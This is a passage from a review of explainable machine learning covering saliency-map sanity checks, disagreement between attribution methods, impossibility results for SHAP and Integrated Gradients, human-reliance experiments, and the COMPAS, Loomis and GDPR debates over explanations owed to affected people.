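Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, so they can't retrain it. For example, a hospital that bought its system from a supplier couldn't use ROAR, which requires retraining.

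Retraining also changes what the test measures. ROAR measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which can differ from whether the original model used it. Suppose a lender's model uses steady income and ignores length of residence, but people with a steady income have nearly always lived at the same address for a long time. An explanation that ranks income first is correct. But when the tester removes income, the new model can learn to use length of residence and may be almost as accurate as before, which makes the explanation look wrong.

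### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also create a task in which they know what the model must use. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added shapes to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate, which would have been impossible without using the relevant object, so a faithful saliency map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Both methods they tested did this.

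Planting a known cause is the closest of these tests to a direct check, but it depends on the model having learned that cause. Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. The network was about 77% accurate, so when a saliency map highlights the baboon instead of the espresso, the method may be wrong, or the map may correctly show why the network made a mistake.

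Success on an artificial task also may not carry over to a real one. Mathematical checks on simple models have the same weakness. Günther and colleagues note that LIME recovers the weights of a linear model and that SHAP recovers the components of a generalised additive model. These results are reassuring, but people can already understand such models without LIME or SHAP.

### Randomising the model

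Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. A network's weights store what it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers erases that learning, so an explanation of it should change. If the saliency map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanations by randomising a network's weights in two ways. The first method started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, comparing the new saliency map with the original at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a Google image network. The second method randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest unchanged.

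They also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Then they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They explain that if maps of CT scans stay the same when a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

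Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM uses these pictures to sharpen Grad-CAM's heat map. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays looked almost the same after all its weights were replaced with random ones.

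Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the original object after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the signs included, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost immediately. The maps keep their shape because both methods multiply by the input, so a white digit stands out from its black background regardless of the model's weights.

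Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked very similar to the maps from the methods that failed. This is strong evidence against judging saliency maps by eye. A person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as a sign that the network recognised the bird's shape, when the same outline would appear for a network that had learned nothing.

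### Criticism of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of images affected the results. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, a good map of the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because there is nothing else in the image to respond to. The two maps may then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks.

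Yona and Greenfeld therefore repeated the comparison on the tasks with planted causes, where trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the picture. This time Guided Backpropagation passed. Its map for the network trained on photograph pairs covered only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both photographs. So the method is not always independent of the model. But their evidence is mainly example maps, and on ordinary pictures a user still can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

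Binder and colleagues found that randomisation and deletion tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on tests that randomised the network, but clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients on tests that blurred regions of the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, likewise says that the methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests had done well on other measures.

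Binder and colleagues traced part of the conflict to noise. Maps do better on the randomisation test the more they change, and a map of random dots changes completely every time. They proved that pure noise gets close to the best possible score on structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare maps. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test.

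The rest of their explanation concerns the network itself. When a researcher randomises only the layers near the output, the earlier layers keep their trained weights. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some modern networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar. This is a good objection to partial randomisation, but a weaker one to the X-ray example, where Adebayo and colleagues had replaced every weight.

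None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The randomisation test can show that a method is insensitive to the model on a given task, but a good score doesn't show that the method's maps are correct, and the scores are a poor basis for ranking methods. Researchers still overlook these limits. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image model and found that randomisation changed the maps. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although random dots would also have passed the test.

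### When explanations disagree

Because the tests conflict, practitioners have little basis for choosing between two methods that explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies about this problem. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

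The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the numbers themselves, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. One described a loan denial for which bankruptcy made denial more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The last column of the table shows how well LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on photographs divided into regions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

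| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both explanations | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | How similarly the explanations order a chosen set of features | 0.90 |
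| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both put in the same order | 0.93 |

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two tabular datasets, and on news articles and photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For individual pixels rather than regions of the photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. Methods tended to disagree more when there were more features and the models were more complex.

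Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the method that multiplies gradients by the input. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. In the loan model, steady income has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a contribution of 0.45, and both numbers are correct. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, but a user who treats both as answers to "which feature mattered most?" may be misled.

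To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicted COMPAS risk categories. In 68% of responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7% of those that involved it. Common reasons, none of which involved checking the explanation against the model, were that a method was newer or had better theory behind it, that its explanation matched intuition, or that LIME and SHAP were the usual tools for tabular data.

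Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, comes from these 14 people, so the true share could be quite different.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the developer setting how much disagreement to accept. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake.

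### A limit on what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can reveal

Better testing can't remove every problem, because certain methods can't answer some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied questions about what a model would do if one feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

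The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its curve would get alone.

The problem appears in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose an applicant with an income of 50,000 scores 0.70 and the baseline, an income of zero, scores 0.20. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, 0.50. One model with these scores might give 0.75 at an income of 55,000, while another might peak at 50,000 and give 0.65 at 55,000. The attribution is the same for both models, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning more would help. Linearity allows the same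 construction with many features, because the other features can have their own curves.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

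Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the attribution satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability that the rule detects the behaviour, across all models that have it. Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule correctly reports the behaviour's absence, across all models that lack it. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each and reaches the same limit. So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further evidence.

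The guarantee fails in the worst case, but SHAP might still work on typical trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people who use saliency maps are seldom interested in single pixels.

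Gradients are still reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work for linear models. SHAP still divides the difference from a baseline among the features, as it is defined to do, but it is a mistake to use that division to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. This works if there is a known limit, L, on how fast the output can change. Suppose the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

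1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For an effect of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and a limit of 1, five trials give a 92% chance. The cost grows quickly with the number of features that vary together, and ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, need about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. That may still be affordable for a fast model, but hundreds of pixels would be out of reach for this method.

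### Explanations that are true but uninformative

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still be useless. For example, "The score depends on the information in the application" is true of any lending model. Günther and colleagues point out that the usual criteria of faithfulness and stability don't rule out such trivial explanations. They exclude them by requiring an explanation to make the set of possible models less complex.

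Counterfactual explanations fail this standard if users know only that the model's output varies smoothly. They become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, the same condition that makes repeated trials work. For example, suppose a lender guarantees that 1,000 of extra debt never changes a score by more than 0.01, and an applicant learns that she would just reach the approval threshold with 2,000 less debt. Anyone otherwise identical to her whose debt is within 1,000 of that lower level must then score within 0.01 of the threshold. Without the guarantee, nothing certain about those people's scores follows from her explanation.

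Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple, and they prove a first version of this. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem instead concerns particular questions about a feature. Limiting how fast the model's output changes makes counterfactuals informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that it doesn't make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable for the questions they studied.

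Researchers still have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, although about 17% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed proposed new evaluation measures. A model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide what the model does, and Günther and colleagues note that this is hard to detect by auditing the explanations afterwards.

### Approximate answers to narrow questions

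Even if Afroogh and colleagues are right that no post-hoc explanation is known to be faithful, an approximate one could be good enough for a narrow question, as long as the user states the question in advance and can check the answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this by requiring an explanation to match either the model or "the specific behavioral property it targets". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then looking for a method that solves it directly.

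An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes could compute attributions for 10,000 rejected applications, pick the 200 where postcode seems to matter most, change the postcode in each and run the model again. The attributions only help her decide where to look, so errors in them may waste her time but don't lead to a false accusation. She should also test a random sample of the remaining applications, because a low attribution doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant.

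The same reasoning applies to surrogates. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of applications may acceptably summarize how the lender treats applicants in general, if the lender reports the error rate. But for the reasons Rudin gave, it is a poor basis for telling one applicant why she was rejected. The auditor can check a single case by running the model again. An applicant usually can't, so she has to rely on the lender to check.

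## Whether explanations help people understand and rely on a model

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it changes what people do with the model. DARPA's psychology team expected explanations to give people a better mental model of the system, which would help them judge when to rely on its outputs and so make better decisions. In some experiments, explanations improved people's mental models but not their judgement of when to rely on the system or their decisions.

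### Trust and appropriate reliance

Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which they define as psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on it because its outputs have proved consistent and checkable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by recording whether they follow the model. To find out whether reliance is appropriate, they also have to record separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

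Suppose users decide 100 yes-or-no cases with help from a model that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 70% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, users who reject a wrong output always decide correctly.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
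|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 76 |
| Outputs accepted in total | 64 | 88 |

The users became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 30 percentage points to 10. They made more correct decisions because they accepted more outputs, and most outputs were right. This would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy, but someone who accepted every output without looking would have scored 80.

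People can do better than the model only if they reject more wrong outputs than right ones. In both conditions here, two-thirds of the outputs people rejected were correct (24 of 36 without explanations and 8 of 12 with them), so the explanations helped mainly by leading people to reject fewer outputs.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right in only 50 cases and users accepted the same percentages, explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 65 to 55. Explanations would make no difference to that number if the model were right two-thirds of the time. Explanations that seem to help overall could therefore do harm in a group of cases where the model is less accurate.

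### What people want from an explanation

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and he drew four findings from the older literature.

The first is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had expected, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods. Asked why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, points out that such questions are often easier to answer than requests for all the causes, because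 the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. In Miller's example, a spider differs from a beetle in its eyes and wings too, but mentioning one difference is enough. People find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalisation seldom satisfies them without a causal explanation. Finally, explaining is a social activity in which the speaker considers what the listener already knows. When the user in Miller's example asks how the program knew there were eight legs, the program highlights them in the picture.

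Common explanation methods meet these expectations only partly. The baseline in a Shapley calculation provides a contrast, but it may not be the one the user has in mind. An applicant who wonders why a colleague with a similar income got a loan learns little from a comparison with the average applicant. LIME is selective in that it limits the number of features, but neither method accounts for what the bank has already told the applicant.

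Miller's review is a good guide to which explanations people find satisfying, but these may not be the ones that help them decide. An explanation that selects one cause can leave out the detail that would have made the listener doubt the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites psychological research in which people's explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong. A program that explained itself as well as a person does might have the same effect.

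### Readable models and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether explanations help people understand and rely on a model in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave practically the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. The formula was the model itself, so participants who saw it had a faithful explanation.

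The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so they understood it better. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

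Understanding the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. But those who saw the short formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in their model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

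The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not see it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. People who could predict the model well might also have stayed close to the high price they had just guessed for it. Two further experiments supported this account:

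- About 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
- Another 800 participants used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Without it, the disadvantage returned.

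The evidence for the warning is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to see it or not, whereas the experiment with early estimates differed from the first two in other ways, such as a shorter training phase. In both cases, the formula no longer made people worse at catching mistakes, but it did not make them better at it.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that these studies used models that were much better at the task than the participants. The table shows four of these studies.

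| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Detecting fake reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In every case the model alone would have done better, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept more of the model's outputs would have raised their accuracy, as in the worked example.

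Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned an extra bonus for high accuracy, and on the reviews they could not earn it just by accepting all of the model's answers.

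One group saw the model's answer and a confidence score, the model's estimate of the probability that the answer was right. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were words that LIME had identified as influential or phrases that a researcher had picked out. For logic questions, they were short written arguments.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence score, which was better than either the people or the model alone. When the words supporting the model's answer were also highlighted, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve results over confidence scores, even when a person had written the explanations.

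On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the overall figures don't show. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Most of its mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less.

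They also tried showing people arguments for two answers whenever the model was unsure. As intended, people then agreed less often with its uncertain outputs. This could improve their accuracy only if they found better answers, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants who saw this adaptive form of explanation, written by a person, were more likely to say the model's assistance had helped than those who saw only confidence scores, but their accuracy showed no matching improvement. The shares who said it had helped were 70% versus 57% for beer reviews, 65% versus 49% for books, and 63% versus 45% for logic questions.

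Professionals can misjudge explanations too. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used interpretability tools, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this work as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' own survey, 26 of 34 researchers and practitioners said explanations had helped moderately or significantly in a recent project. These answers are hard to interpret because the respondents may also have misjudged the explanations, and only four had conducted a user study.

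### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

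When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for two tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, still below the model alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

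Whether the AI gave an explanation had no significant effect on either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommended that researchers pay less attention to explanations. That is reasonable given the average result, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. Explanations might help with some kinds of AI and do harm with others, and the team had too few studies to test this.

A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

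This finding doesn't settle whether explanations help people make better choices. As the worked example shows, explanations can increase the improvement over people alone just by making them accept more outputs from a good model. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how the AI would have done by itself, and only 54 of the 451 experiments measured that. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways.

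AI agents carried out the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A second agent from a different developer audited 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers also checked samples themselves, but they consider these checks too small to establish reliability.

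The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared participants who saw only a prediction with others who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. Participants who saw only the prediction were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The most persuasive explanations also slowed participants down considerably. The separate analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues had found with highlighted words.

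### Conditions under which explanations have helped

One way to reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, is to make people think about the case before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think*, which *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites, reports that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. These are interface features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking users for their own decision first. The apartment experiment with early estimates is consistent with this result. These features add time to every case, including the majority in which the model is right.

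The content of an explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, describes earlier research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted. When both were wrong in the same direction, they could doubly mislead people. Non-experts were more likely to rely too much on the AI, perhaps because they had less knowledge to check an explanation against.

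*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites another positive result. According to the cited paper's title, explanations can reduce overreliance during decision-making. This is most plausible where an explanation makes an answer easier to check. If a model claims that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, a lawyer can read the clause in a minute instead of searching 80 pages. Highlighted words in a beer review save much less effort, because the reader still has to consider the whole review.

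*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. In its first study, participants see the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision, so researchers can measure what the explanation adds. Many studies can't measure this because they compare people who have both with people who have neither.

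### How few papers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods have not been tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

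The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "study". The search looked for words like "user" or "human" next to words like "test", "trial" or "interview", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would have counted as having no human evaluation. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of machine-learning conferences found 11%, and an earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found one in five. These counts cover different papers, but user studies are a minority in all of them.

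The 128 evaluations also had weaknesses that a better search would not fix. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some tested students when the intended users were doctors or pilots, and others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously poor alternative. Such questions measure opinions, which did not match performance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

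### Verifying outputs instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues conclude from this record that the field should stop trying to earn users' trust through post-hoc explanations. They propose that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and that scientific communities set rules for certifying systems that pass. Users could then rely on a system because it has performed well, without understanding how it works. They accept that developers may still find explanations useful for debugging.

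The experiments give this proposal some support. In Bansal and colleagues' study, confidence scores worked as well as explanations, and confidence scores come from verification. The raw scores for reviews were unreliable, so the team adjusted them by comparing the model's answers with known ones. In the apartment study, a simple warning about unusual cases helped people correct mistakes more than the full formula did.

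Verification also has limits. A user who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still can't tell whether a particular case is among the other 20%. Outcomes may take years to observe, and they can mislead. For instance, checking the pneumonia network against recorded deaths would not have exposed the asthma problem. Doctors might have caught it by comparing predictions with medical knowledge, but they needed a readable rule to prompt them to look at patients with asthma.

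The best reply to Afroogh and colleagues is therefore that explanations can show people what to verify. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's formula that it placed a high value on every bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They note that this analysis would have been harder with a black box. Yet seeing the formula made their participants less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers could take their time examining the model, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

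## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A loan applicant can't overrule the model that rejects her, as a loan officer can, so an explanation helps her mainly if it lets her challenge the decision. The bank is accountable to her only if she learns the reasons, has a way to contest them, and someone with the power to change the decision has to answer her. If the bank hears no appeals, knowing the reasons won't get her the loan. If she can appeal but doesn't know the reasons, she has to guess what to argue. Even an informed appeal will fail if the employee who handles it can't override the model's score.

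### The COMPAS dispute

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the American news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the charges they faced over the next two years. The journalists didn't have the formula used to calculate the scores. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
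|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that the third row was the right comparison. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, so Northpointe denied that the scores were biased.

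Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how the three measures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, FNR and PPV are the percentages in the first, second and third rows, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. In these records, p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a new score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, its FPR would still be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. As long as p differs between the groups, no score that sometimes wrongly predicts reoffending can have the same FPR, FNR and PPV for both. The values of p are also questionable, because the records count new charges, and police may charge Black residents more readily for the same conduct.

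This dispute was about which errors matter most, so publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled it. But the formula's secrecy was central to *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016.

### A sentence based partly on a secret score

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to using a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned a COMPAS assessment that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret.

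The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as it did not determine the sentence. It required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the weights were secret, that the scores rested on data about groups, and that some studies had raised the question of whether they rated minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

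The warnings cautioned judges but gave them no way to check whether a particular score was wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that her court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

Being able to check the inputs is a safeguard, but it may not be enough. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (Wexler, 2017) described Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form. Without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers, he couldn't show the parole board how much the mistake had raised his score. He needed only the score he would have received with the correct answer, which Northpointe could have supplied without publishing the formula.

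### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, organisations that make automated decisions about people must tell them so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

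None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71, which is part of the preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) claimed in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the new law would effectively create a right to explanation. They saw this as a challenge for the industry and an opportunity for computer scientists to design models and explanations to meet it.

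Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the regulation doesn't require organisations to explain individual decisions. Legislators had considered a binding right to an explanation but left it in a recital, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people when they obtain the data, usually before making any decision, so the information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should also require only a general description. On this reading, a bank would have to tell applicants that it scores them on income and payment history, but wouldn't have to tell a rejected applicant which of these had counted against her.

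In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, most obviously to contest a decision under Article 22. They also doubted that describing a system is separate from explaining its decisions, since anyone who fully understands the system and knows the inputs can work out the decision. This is true of a short formula, but a general description of a neural network that nobody can follow may leave individual decisions unexplained.

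### A phone contract for €10 a month

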